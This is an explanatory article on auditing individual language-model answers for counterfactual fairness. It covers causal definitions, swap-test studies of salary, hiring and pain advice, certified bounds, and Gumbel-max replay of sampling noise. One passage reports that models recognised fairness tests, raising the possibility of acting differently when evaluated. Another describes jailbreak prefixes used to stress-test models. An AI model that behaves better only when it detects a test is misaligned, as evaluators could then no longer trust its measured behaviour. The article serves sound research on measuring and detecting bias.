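# Auditing individual language model responses for counterfactual fairness

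## What does it mean to audit one response?

An individual-level audit of a language model examines whether the model's response to one user would have been different if a protected attribute of that user had been different. Protected attributes are characteristics, such as race, sex or age, on the basis of which the law forbids certain unequal treatment. The question comes from research on algorithmic fairness, where *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) made it a formal criterion for software that makes predictions about people in areas such as lending, insurance and policing.

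Most bias testing of language models examines many responses together. A swap test changes a cue (the text that signals group membership to the model, such as a name) across many prompts and compares the average outcomes. It can show that a model advises women and men differently on average. A woman who wants to know whether the one answer she received was biased needs a different test, and much of the difficulty lies in defining exactly what it should measure.

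### A job offer

In an invented example, a user called Laura asks a chatbot whether to accept a job offer or negotiate. The chatbot has her first name on file from an earlier conversation, and the name signals a woman. It tells her to accept. An auditor then sends the same message many times. With "Laura" on file, the model recommends accepting with probability 0.6 and negotiating with probability 0.4. With "Thomas" on file and nothing else changed, each recommendation has probability 0.5.

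Laura's suspicion is reasonable. According to *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT stored details such as the user's name and had access to the name in roughly 15% of a user's chats. Advice about job offers also varies with gender. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 80,000 queries to four models, with only first names and pronouns to indicate the candidate's gender. All four recommended higher salary targets to men. The gap was smallest in Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest in Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) had users state their sex, ethnicity or migrant status and asked for an opening salary demand 30 times in each condition. The suggested figures differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons between groups.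 These are population-level results, so they can't settle whether Laura is right about her own case.

### Where the randomness comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes this process as a repeated cycle. A neural network turns the prompt and the text so far into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampler then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, and the program appends it to the text. The cycle repeats until the sampler draws a special token that ends the text. The random numbers behind the draws are the sampling noise. Because of this noise, the same message can produce "accept" on one run and "negotiate" on the next.

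To keep the arithmetic visible, suppose that Laura's answer hangs on a single token. The sampler picks a number $u$ evenly between 0 and 1 and outputs "accept" if $u$ is below 0.6. (In a real answer of several hundred tokens, 0.6 would be the combined probability of all the texts that amount to advice to accept.)

The gap between Laura and Thomas depends on the temperature, which controls how evenly the probability spreads over the tokens. A high temperature flattens the distribution, and a temperature near zero puts almost all the probability on the most likely token. Suppose the invented probabilities hold at temperature 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so Laura's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.69, and at temperature 0.1 it reaches 0.98. Thomas's stays at 0.5 throughout, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 48 even though the network hasn't changed. An auditor who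 reruns Laura's message at a different temperature from the one used for her response is therefore measuring a different system.

### Three levels of causal question

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. "What advice do men get?" and "What advice would she have got?" belong to different levels, even though they sound like the same question.

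| Level | Pearl's notation | Question about the job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | $P(y \mid x)$ | How often do men in the chat logs receive "accept"? |
| Intervention | $P(y \mid do(x), z)$ | How often does the model output "accept" if an auditor puts "Thomas" on file and sends Laura's message? |
| Counterfactual | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ | Laura's name was on file and she received "accept". Would she have received "negotiate" with "Thomas" on file? |

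Chat logs are enough to measure association, but they mix the model's behaviour with other differences between the men and women who write in. Men may ask about different jobs or word their questions differently. Setting the name by hand, written $do(x)$, removes this problem because the message stays the same. The counterfactual question adds the facts of the case, namely that this user had name $x'$ and got answer $y'$.

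Pearl's rule is that information from a lower level cannot answer a question from a higher one. His illustration is a drug trial. Researchers cannot go back to the patients who took the drug and watch how the same patients would have fared without it. A language model makes a far more convenient subject than a patient, since it keeps no memory between calls beyond the text that goes in. The auditor can send Laura's exact message under both names as often as the budget allows, and so learn the probabilities for her message and not merely for an average one. (This works for the first message of a chat. As Eloundou and colleagues point out, a different first reply might have led the user to write something different next, so nobody can simply replay a whole conversation under another name.)

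Rerunning the model cannot recover the random draw that produced Laura's answer, because every rerun uses fresh noise. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) says that interventions "only allow us to sample unrelated new observations".

The single-token sampler shows how much this matters. Laura got "accept", so her $u$ was below 0.6. If the sampler with "Thomas" on file outputs "accept" whenever $u$ is below 0.5, her answer would have changed only if $u$ fell between 0.5 and 0.6, which has a probability of one in six. If it instead outputs "accept" whenever $u$ is 0.5 or more, her answer would have changed for every $u$ below 0.5, which has a probability of five in six. This reversed rule is contrived, but no number of reruns can exclude it, because both rules give the same probabilities of "accept", 0.6 with "Laura" on file and 0.5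 with "Thomas".

Ravfogel and colleagues state that two causal models can give the same predictions for every intervention but different ones for counterfactuals. To work out what Laura would have read, an auditor must therefore choose a coupling, a rule that links the randomness of the actual response to that of the counterfactual one. Ravfogel's and Chatzi's teams both use Gumbel-max sampling, a way of drawing tokens that lets the noise stay fixed while the prompt changes.

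### The definition of counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues start from a structural causal model, a set of equations stating how each variable arises from its causes and from background noise. Write $A$ for the protected attribute, $X$ for everything else on record about the person, $U$ for the background factors that nobody observes, and $\hat{Y}$ for the algorithm's output. The output is counterfactually fair if, for a person whose attribute is $a$ and whose other recorded facts are $x$,

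$$P(\hat{Y}_{a}(U) = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'}(U) = y \mid x, a)$$

for every outcome $y$ and every other value $a'$ that the attribute could take. The part after the bar is the same on both sides, and this is the point of the formula. It holds the evidence about the actual person. Only the subscript changes, and it stands for rewriting the attribute inside the equations.

Computing either side takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the background factors from the recorded data. Action sets the attribute to its new value. Prediction runs the equations again with the inferred factors and the new value.

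Their car insurance example illustrates the steps. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also like red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a version with made-up numbers, a driver's taste for red is $X = A + U$, where $A$ is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and $U$ is aggressiveness. For a driver from the group with a taste of 3, abduction gives $U = 2$, action sets $A$ to 0, and prediction gives a taste of 2. An insurer who charges by taste for red would have charged this driver less had the driver's race been different, so the price is unfair even though the formula doesn't include race. Charging by $X - A$ is fair because the value is 2 whichever race the driver is, but this formula uses race explicitly. Deleting the protected attribute from the inputs can therefore create the unfairness it was meant to prevent.

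Laura's case fails the definition if the name on file is all that changes, since 0.6 does not equal 0.5. But the definition compares only the two distributions, not the answer she received. A model that tosses a fair coin between "accept" and "negotiate" for everyone, with a separate toss in each imagined world, satisfies the definition, even though Laura's answer would have been different half the time. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter version that requires the two outputs to match, but left it aside, partly because they found it unclear whether an independent source of randomness is unfair.

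They also discuss a quantity that does take the actual answer into account:

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a'}(U) \neq y \mid x, a, \hat{Y} = y)$$

This is the probability that the output would have changed, given that it was $y$. It applies Pearl's third level to a decision, and in Laura's case it was one in six under one coupling and five in six under another. Kusner and colleagues think it a poor guide for designing a new algorithm, which has no outputs yet to condition on, but useful for assessing an existing decision process, as an auditor with a response in hand is doing. An individual-level audit therefore has two separate targets: whether the odds were different for Laura, and whether her answer would have been different.

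Either target is more demanding than equal averages. The same authors observe that if an algorithm discriminated strongly against half of the individuals and equally strongly in favour of the other half, the average effect of the attribute would be zero. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) makes a related point about demographic parity, which is a statement about association: outcomes must have the same distribution in each group. Silva argues that for any predictor that satisfies parity, one can describe a world that fits all the data and in which the predictor is not counterfactually fair.

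All of this depends on a causal model. Kusner and colleagues concede that data cannot in general refute structural equations, even when the data come from experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. For a chatbot, the harder part to model is how Laura's sex affected the message she typed, since that influence runs through her whole life. The path from prompt to answer is software, which whoever runs the model can inspect.

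### Similar people, or the same person

An older idea avoids imagined worlds altogether. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require that an algorithm treat similar people similarly, a condition known as individual fairness. They let the algorithm $M$ assign each person a distribution over outcomes, which suits a language model well, and demand that for any two people $x$ and $y$

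$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

Here $d$ measures how different the two people are in the respects relevant to the task, and $D$ measures how different their distributions are. One choice for $D$ is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For Laura and an actual Thomas who sent the same message, $D$ is $(0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1$, so the advice passes if $d$ is at least 0.1. If a first name has no bearing on whether to take a job, $d$ is zero and the advice fails.

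Individual fairness depends on $d$, which somebody has to supply. Dwork and colleagues imagine a regulator imposing the measure or a civil rights organisation proposing it, and they call its availability "one of the most challenging aspects" of their framework. In the red car example, it is hard to choose a measure because two drivers could count as similar if they have the same taste in cars or if they are equally aggressive. Individual fairness leaves that choice to whoever writes the metric, whereas counterfactual fairness compares each driver only with a counterfactual version of the same driver and uses the causal model to settle the question.

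The two ideas become the same if one ignores every link between the attribute and the rest of the person, as *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) notes. Changing Laura's sex then changes nothing else about her, so her counterpart is an identical user with a different label. Much testing of language models works this way under the name of counterfactual fairness. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Voria et al., 2025) requires only that the output stay the same for inputs that are identical except for the sensitive attribute. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen et al., 2026) cites Kusner's formula, then builds pairs of prompts from one template, changing only the demographic expression. It requires similar conclusions, assumptions and tone, but not identical wording, and exempts requests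 to which the demographic information is relevant.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) openly defends this narrower scope. Its method tests whether a deployed scoring system's own use of stand-ins for protected attributes changed a specific decision. This requires only the ability to query the system, not a similarity metric or a causal model of society. That seems the right trade-off for auditing software, but it means the audit cannot detect any effect Laura's sex had before she submitted her application.

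### Direct and total effects

The standard terms for describing that blind spot are "total effect" and "direct effect". The total effect of an attribute is the change in outcome when the attribute changes and whatever depends on it may change too. The direct effect is the change when everything else stays fixed. If Laura had been a man, the employer might have offered more money, and she might have described the offer more bluntly. Suppose the model recommends accepting with probability 0.35 when it receives this blunter message about a better offer with "Thomas" on file. The total effect on the probability of "accept" is then a drop from 0.6 to 0.35, and the direct effect is the drop from 0.6 to 0.5. The model receives only text, not Laura's sex itself, so an auditor who tries to measure the direct effect of sex actually measures the effect of a cue, such as a name.

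Fixed at what, though? Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, separates two answers. Let $x^*$ be the actual value of the attribute, $x$ the alternative, and $Z$ the intermediate variables, here the message and the offer. The controlled direct effect fixes $Z$ at a value $z$ that the investigator picks, and the natural direct effect fixes it at the value it took under $x^*$:

$$\text{controlled: } Y_{xz}(u) - Y_{x^*z}(u) \qquad \text{natural: } Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}(u)}(u) - Y_{x^*}(u)$$

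A test that runs both names through a standard template estimates a controlled effect. An audit of the response to Laura needs the natural effect, which is measured using the message she actually wrote. Pearl explains that ordinary medical experiments cannot generally estimate the natural effect, because that would require testing the same patient both treated and untreated. A chatbot audit doesn't face this obstacle, because Laura's message is on file and can be rerun with the other name.

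The result can depend on what the audit holds fixed. Eloundou and colleagues tested a real user's request for five project ideas for "ECE", which ChatGPT interpreted sometimes as education and sometimes as engineering. The user's name affected how often it used each interpretation. When they changed "5" to "some", the difference between names disappeared. Finding no difference on a template is therefore weak evidence about the message a given user typed, and finding one is not much stronger evidence.

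Hiring disputes usually concern the direct effect. Pearl quotes a US appeals court, which in 1996 described the central question as whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". But people can still disagree about whether a decision was fair when the direct effect is zero. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) splits the total effect into natural direct and indirect parts, and defines measures of discrimination for groups ranging from a whole population down to a single individual. Deciding which indirect parts are objectionable takes a moral judgment as well as mathematics. Kusner and colleagues discuss the University of California, Berkeley, where women in the 1970s tended to apply to courses with higher rejection rates. Someone who sees the choice of course as the applicant's own will accept an effect that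 runs through it, and Kusner and colleagues offer a version of their definition that counts only effects through routes judged unfair. The same issue arises in Laura's case if women on average describe their offers more hesitantly and the model gives hesitant writers more cautious advice. One then has to decide whether that is discrimination or attentiveness, which is a separate question from whether "had she been a man" describes anything definite.

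### The user and the person judged

So far the person at risk has been the user. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness towards the user first-person fairness. They contrast it with third-person fairness, the focus of most earlier research, which concerns people whom a system ranks or judges, such as loan applicants, defendants and job candidates. One chat can involve both kinds. In their example, Lakisha asks a chatbot for help with a reference letter for Emily, and the result affects Emily as well.

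The same formulas apply to screening applications and to chat, but the practical work differs. If the employer in Laura's story used a model to screen applications, the cue in her résumé would be entangled with her schools, clubs and work history, and an auditor would have to decide how much of the document to rewrite. The outcome, an interview or a rejection, would be easy to read. In a chat, the auditor can easily replace the stored name with another, but the outcome is harder to read because it is a page of prose that the user may or may not follow.

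First-person cases also leave more room for legitimate difference. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge an argument for adapting some answers to a user's likely demographics if users benefit, and the opposing argument that names do not reliably reveal demographics. First-person cases are also harder to notice. A rejected applicant at least knows about the rejection, but Laura sees only her own answer, which reads like sensible advice, and not the one Thomas would have received.

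## What do population-level swap tests show, and what do they leave out?

Job applicants can rarely tell why an employer didn't call, so economists have studied hiring using fictitious applicants. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They randomly assigned each résumé a name typical of either White or Black Americans. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black names. Because the assignment was random, differences in qualifications could not explain the gap.

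The experiment could measure only the average effect of a name. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would have become suspicious, so each employer saw a given résumé under only one. Nobody could tell which of the employers who ignored Lakisha would have called Emily. An auditor can send a language model the same résumé under both names, but most researchers who adapted the experiment to language models still averaged the results.

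Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns and other clues to race or sex. Eight language models then rated the candidates from 1 to 5. On average, the models rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. The race result is the reverse of what Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers. In checks on GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompt, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidance, or moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia.

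### Stored names in real chats

In Gaebler's study, the model judged candidates. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* was the first large swap test on a chatbot's own users, and on real chats. Eloundou and colleagues took requests sent to ChatGPT, covering 66 tasks in nine domains, and had six models answer them with different names on file for the user. The names signalled two genders and four races. Because there were millions of responses to compare and users' privacy to protect, the researchers had another language model grade pairs of answers to the same request, judging whether the difference between them reflected a harmful stereotype.

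Most differences that names produce in responses are trivial. In an example from OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, an older version greets one user with "Hey Jack!" and another with "Hi Jill!". OpenAI found no difference in overall quality between groups, and its grader flagged a harmful stereotype in fewer than 1% of the differences that names produced, or around 0.1% of all cases. The rate was highest in older models and in open-ended tasks with long answers, such as writing a story. Eloundou and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training, the reinforcement learning that follows initial training, and found that it markedly reduced the stereotypes.

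These rates depend on the grader's accuracy. It agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender, but agreement was weaker on race and ethnicity, so a low rate of racial stereotypes is less reassuring than a low rate of gender stereotypes. The rates also cover only stereotyping, so they miss cases where a name makes the advice worse without making it stereotypical.

A chatbot may also have stored more about a user than a name. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) argues that tests of model behaviour should include personalisation. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), adding a user profile to memory significantly changed how 11 of 15 models performed on tests of emotional understanding, nearly always for the worse. The models also showed demographic biases when they gave emotional advice.

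### Advice about pay

Some of the clearest gaps reported since OpenAI's study are in salary advice. Born and colleagues ran 80,000 salary queries with names and pronouns, and the gap in men's favour averaged $5,820. They put little weight on that pooled figure because the models differed so much. They also ran 6,000 open-ended queries that made the user's gender explicit and were modelled on what professionals had typed into a negotiation-coaching tool. These covered three occupations and two ages, 35 and 45. In all six combinations, the recommended salary was higher for men, by $2,408 on average.

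Salary is the easiest part of the advice to check, but advice on other terms differed by gender. In the open-ended answers, 80% of mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 61% of mentions of stock options were in advice to men. When the models ranked 25 negotiable terms by importance, remote work and parental leave rose most with a woman's name, while stock options and relocation assistance rose most with a man's. Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a caregiver or a breadwinner. The models' rankings followed this stereotype closely, with a rank correlation of 0.71 in absolute value between each term's gender gap and its rating.

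One defence of giving women and men different advice is that the models are predicting what each group tends to want. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to a woman who has revealed nothing about her own preferences is statistical discrimination, even if the average is accurate. Advice based on that average may still suit some women, but comparing the average responses given to women and men can't distinguish them from the women whom the advice steers away from money they would have asked for.

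Other studies also found pay gaps favoring men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), models estimated salaries from matched résumés. Under one prompt condition, mean estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in every combination tested. Differences by race varied much more across models. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports lower average pay for women from every model tested except GPT-4 and Gemini.

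### Applications and pain

Two other large tests in the autumn of 2026 found almost no effect. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked a finding from an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, where models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some of those claimants when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 files each for hiring, lending and medical triage and put 40 different names on them. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the files, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked them in sets of four. This took 40,726 requests, counting side experiments.

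The plan included 36 comparisons. In each domain and format, Black, Hispanic and Asian names were compared with White names, and women's names with men's. With that many comparisons, a few will look significant by chance, so researchers correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each one. None of the 36 was significant after this correction. The closest to significance was in hiring, where files with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale than files with White names.

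A null result is informative only if the test could have detected a disparity, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would recover them. The analysis estimated a planted gap of 0.5 standard deviations at 0.48, but could not distinguish gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. After adding more data, they could exclude any hiring penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 places in a ranking of four, which is below the 0.067 places that the charitable-aid benchmark had reported for Asian names. They couldn't exclude a penalty of that size in lending or triage.

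It is well documented that American clinicians undertreat pain in Black and Hispanic patients. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested language models for similar bias. The main part of the study used 17 models in 24 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Each model read descriptions of patients, rated their pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to offer opioids, with the patient's race and sex either stated or suggested by a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six were significant under a looser correction within each model, and in all six the Black patient received a higher pain rating or more offers of opioids.

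The total of 1,386 comparisons slightly overstates the study's evidence. Of these, 672 came from a set of only six cases, for which the smallest p-value the test can produce is 2/64, or 0.031. A p-value of 0.031 could have remained significant after the study-wide correction only if more than 800 of the comparisons had p-values at least as small. The stronger evidence comes from the other 714 comparisons, which used 50 cases written by a clinician.

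The pain ratings on those cases are convincing. In 237 of 238 comparisons, Young and Matthews could rule out a difference larger than a quarter of a point. The opioid decisions are much less settled, because the data leave room for gaps that would matter a great deal to patients. Across all comparisons on whether to offer an opioid, they could rule out only differences larger than 16.3 percentage points. An earlier experiment with four models and six cases couldn't rule out differences of about 20 points.

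Both papers also found that things other than the patient or applicant could matter at least as much as demographics. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the file listed first gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish which effect is larger. Rozado (2026), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, also found that most models favoured the first candidate listed when the outcome was desirable. In Young and Matthews's study, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose for the same White male patients ranged from 6% in one model to 93% in another.

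### Why the results conflict

Lack of data doesn't explain the disagreement. The smallest gender gap in salary targets that Born and colleagues report for names is 0.14 standard deviations. Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring ratings were precise enough to detect an effect of about 0.05, so a gap as large as the one in salary targets would have shown up.

A better explanation is that the models were given tasks that left different amounts of latitude. A salary target for a thinly described candidate leaves a lot open, and Born and colleagues deliberately wrote their open-ended prompts to give the models latitude. In Young and Matthews's first experiment, by contrast, the clinical case alone explained between 86% and 100% of the variation in pain ratings, which left little for a name to influence. OpenAI's higher stereotype rates for stories fit the same pattern. Latitude can't fully explain the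 results, though, because *Before a Human Reads the Name* found its pay gaps with matched résumés. Pay may just be strongly associated with sex in the training text.

A model can rate women higher as candidates, as Gaebler and colleagues found, and still advise them to ask for lower salaries. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2024 study in which models favoured some groups when comparing job candidates but penalised the same groups when assigning salaries. A finding about one task therefore can't be assumed to hold for another, even for the same model.

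Vohra and Ravikiran cite another study in which the direction of racial bias reversed between older and newer models. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the final stage of training, in which developers adjust a model towards desirable answers, suppresses overt discrimination but can leave traces that are hard to predict. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that conclusions also vary with the choice of cue.

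Models might also behave well because they recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. When the request had contained one file under four names, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list every time, and they gave that kind of answer 89% of the time when answering in their own words. They also ranked all four files equal. But they did the same with four files that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may have nothing to do with race. When the researchers disguised the test by mixing files of different quality, only 2% of the answers in the models' own words mentioned fairness or bias, and the rankings still showed no demographic effect. Recognition therefore doesn't explain this null result, though it is a good reason to distrust obvious tests.

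Some conflicts probably come from mistakes in the tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran part of the hiring test with new wording, their method of assigning names accidentally put the Black names on weaker applications. Files with Black names averaged 3.01 points and files with White names 3.43, but the gap disappeared among comparable applications.

Young and Matthews twice came close to a misleading result. In a pilot, the case descriptions included the patient's own pain rating, and the models mostly copied it, which would have hidden any bias in their judgement. Later, one model appeared to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than that of White men, but almost all of the difference came from a single White male name. The gap was 0.13 points against "Greg Baker" and 0.01 against "Todd Walsh". They didn't formally test the difference between the two names, but a study with one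 name per group could easily have reported the gap as a racial effect.

### What an average hides

Even if the conflicts were resolved and an auditor had a perfectly accurate average for every model, those averages wouldn't settle Laura's case. The table below uses invented data for four women who ask three models about job offers. Each entry is the change, in percentage points, in the probability of "accept" when the name on file is the woman's own instead of a man's.

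| User | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laura | +10 | +5 | 0 |
| Priya | −20 | +5 | 0 |
| Joan | +10 | +5 | +20 |
| Beth | 0 | +5 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0** | **+5** | **+5** |

Model A passes a test that compares averages, although the name changes the odds for three of the four women, because the changes cancel out. Laura's and Joan's odds shift towards accepting, and Priya's shift twice as far towards negotiating. Models B and C fail by exactly the same margin, but the name affects all four women in B and only Joan in C. Laura therefore has grounds for complaint against A even though it passed, but not against C, where the name didn't change her odds.

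If the true average in a swap test isn't zero, the cue must have shifted the odds for at least one person, although the average doesn't identify who. We can't conclude anything about any individual from a true average of zero.

Opposing effects do cancel in practice when results are pooled. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, sent Spanish-language requests for advice to three models under Chilean names typical of high or low social status. Averaged over nine kinds of task, the effects were small and mostly not significant. In questions about employment they were larger, and their direction depended on the model. GPT-4o mini used a more positive tone with high-status names, by 0.48 standard deviations, while Qwen-2.5 used a warmer tone with low-status names, by 0.37. Pooling those two models would hide most of the effect on each model's users. Pooling can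 also shrink a gap without cancelling it. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, the pay gap fell to under 3 cents on the dollar when the analysis combined all industries.

Checks for unusual cases catch only the larger ones. Vohra and Ravikiran left out each of their 12 files in turn, and no main result moved by more than 0.02 standard deviations. But when every file counts equally, removing one moves the average by only an eleventh of the difference between that file's effect and the average. The check would therefore have missed a file on which the name mattered by 0.2 standard deviations, about four times the largest average effect in their rankings. Young and Matthews also counted changed answers in either direction, which keeps opposite changes from cancelling out. Such a count needs to be compared with the instability floor, the share of answers that change when the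 same prompt is run again.

An auditor could fill in each row of the table by rerunning that woman's message under both names, but few swap tests collect the data for this. Reliably telling a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.5 takes several hundred answers under each name. Young and Matthews collected three answers per clinical case for each identity and type of cue. Born and colleagues ran 20,000 queries per model, but spread them over a small number of standard candidates. Their averages are precise for those candidates but don't show how swapping the name would affect the response to a message as specific as Laura's.

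The answers a model might give one person as a man or as a woman also overlap heavily. In Born and colleagues' study, the largest standardised gap in any model was 0.56. If salary targets for men and women followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen woman would still receive a higher figure than a randomly chosen man about 35% of the time. With the smallest gap, 0.14, she would do so 46% of the time. A biased model may give a woman a high or low figure depending on sampling noise, so she cannot detect the bias from her own answer.

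Like any measure of direct effects, swap tests also miss effects that work through traits correlated with race or sex. Gaebler and colleagues imagine a model that deletes names, pronouns and other clear signs of race and sex before it rates an application. A swap test would find no difference, even if the model gave lower ratings for schools or career breaks more common in one group.

### Certified bounds

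*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called LLMCert-B. It starts from a set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, and adds a random prefix to produce many such sets. The resulting certificate replaces the average with high-confidence upper and lower bounds on the probability that the model's responses to a randomly drawn set are unbiased.

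The statistics behind such a bound can be simple. Suppose an auditor draws 300 sets independently and finds no bias in any of them. If 1% of all sets produced biased responses, the probability of drawing 300 clean ones in a row would be $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$. The auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that the true share is below 1%. (The example is a general illustration, and the numbers are not from LLMCert-B.)

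The certificate improves on an ordinary swap test in two ways. It requires auditors to specify the distribution of prompts to which the guarantee applies, which most audits leave vague. It also counts biased sets instead of averaging signed differences, so a bias against women in one set can't offset a bias against men in another, provided the test for bias recognises both. Chaudhary and colleagues chose demanding distributions, with prefixes that included random strings of tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks (texts written to get round a model's safeguards) and small distortions of those jailbreaks in the model's internal representation of text. The certificates exposed weaknesses in leading models, even though such prefixes take little computation to generate.

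The guarantee is of limited use to Laura because it covers only the distribution the auditor sampled from, and her question had no jailbreak in front of it. Even if the distribution were built from ordinary career questions, her message could be in the 1% that a 99% guarantee leaves out. A test that uses one response per prompt could also miss the kind of bias she is complaining about. The model could answer "accept" under both names, and the set would count as unbiased, even though changing the name had moved the probability of that answer from 0.5 to 0.6.

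## How can an auditor reconstruct what the model would have said?

Rerunning Laura's message with "Thomas" on file is only an intervention, because it draws new sampling noise. To find out what her original response would have been under that name, the auditor must change the name and reuse the sampling noise from the original run.

Chatzi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a model that gives blue as its favourite colour and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. To find out how the answer would have continued with purple, an auditor can replace "blue" with "purple" and have the model generate the rest again. But the new text may instead be a thank-you to the user and the same question in return. This can happen even if "blue" stays in place, because the model samples the new text with different random draws. In their illustration, restoring the original randomness gives an answer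 with the same structure as before, with purple as the colour of lavender.

Language models don't keep a record of this randomness after they answer. In September 2024, Chatzi and colleagues published a method for saving and replaying it. Ravfogel and colleagues independently developed a closely related method at about the same time. Counterfactual generation for language models began with these two methods, which both use Gumbel-max sampling.

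### Gumbel-max sampling

At step $i$ of an answer, the network gives each token $v$ a probability $p_i(v)$. A Gumbel-max sampler then draws a separate random number $g_i(v)$ for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability, and outputs the token with the highest total:

$$t_i = \arg\max_{v}\,\big[\log p_i(v) + g_i(v)\big]$$

The random numbers come from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which $P(g \le x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$. About 97% of them lie between −1.5 and 4.

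With this noise distribution, each token $v$ wins with probability exactly $p(v)$. The probability density for $v$ scoring $x$ while every other token scores less is $p(v)\,e^{-x}\exp(-e^{-x})$, because the token probabilities sum to 1. Integrating over $x$ gives $p(v)$. The outputs therefore have the same distribution as those of any other correct sampler. The formula is useful because the prompt and the network affect only $\log p_i(v)$, while all the randomness is in $g_i(v)$.

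An auditor can therefore keep the second term and recompute the first with another name on file. The table shows this for two invented draws, again assuming that Laura's answer depends on one token.

| | Noise for "accept" / "negotiate" | Scores with "Laura" | Scores with "Thomas" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draw | 1.10 / 0.30 | 0.59 / −0.62: accept | 0.41 / −0.39: accept |
| Second draw | 0.20 / 0.45 | −0.31 / −0.47: accept | −0.49 / −0.24: negotiate |

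Laura reads "accept" in both cases, although her name changed the answer only in the second. She can't tell from the answer which case she is in. With "Laura" on file, the model picks "accept" as long as the noise for "accept" is no more than 0.41 below the noise for "negotiate". With "Thomas" on file, it picks "accept" only if the noise for "accept" is higher. The name therefore changes the answer only when the noise for "accept" is below the noise for "negotiate" by no more than 0.41, which happens with probability 0.10.

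Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each step and regenerate the noise when they need it. The state takes 16 integers per step in the PyTorch library, while the noise would take one number for every token in the vocabulary. Reusing the original seed isn't always enough, because if the auditor changes a word halfway through an answer and restarts from there, the generator starts again from its first number, and the tokens after the change get the noise that was used at the start of the answer.

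### Counterfactual stability

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, had introduced this kind of causal model for medicine. They wanted to identify patients whose outcome would probably have been different if an algorithm had chosen the treatment. Their main requirement was counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome $t$ occurred under probabilities $p$. Under new probabilities $p'$, another outcome $t'$ may replace it only if the probability of $t'$ has grown by a larger factor:

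$$\frac{p'(t')}{p(t')} > \frac{p'(t)}{p(t)}$$

Chatzi and colleagues give an example with two tokens. Token A has probability 0.6, token B has 0.4, and the sampler outputs A. If a change to the prompt shifts the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the replay must output A again, since A has become more likely and B less likely. Gumbel-max sampling guarantees this because A already had the higher score after noise was added, and the change raises A's score and lowers B's while the noise stays the same.

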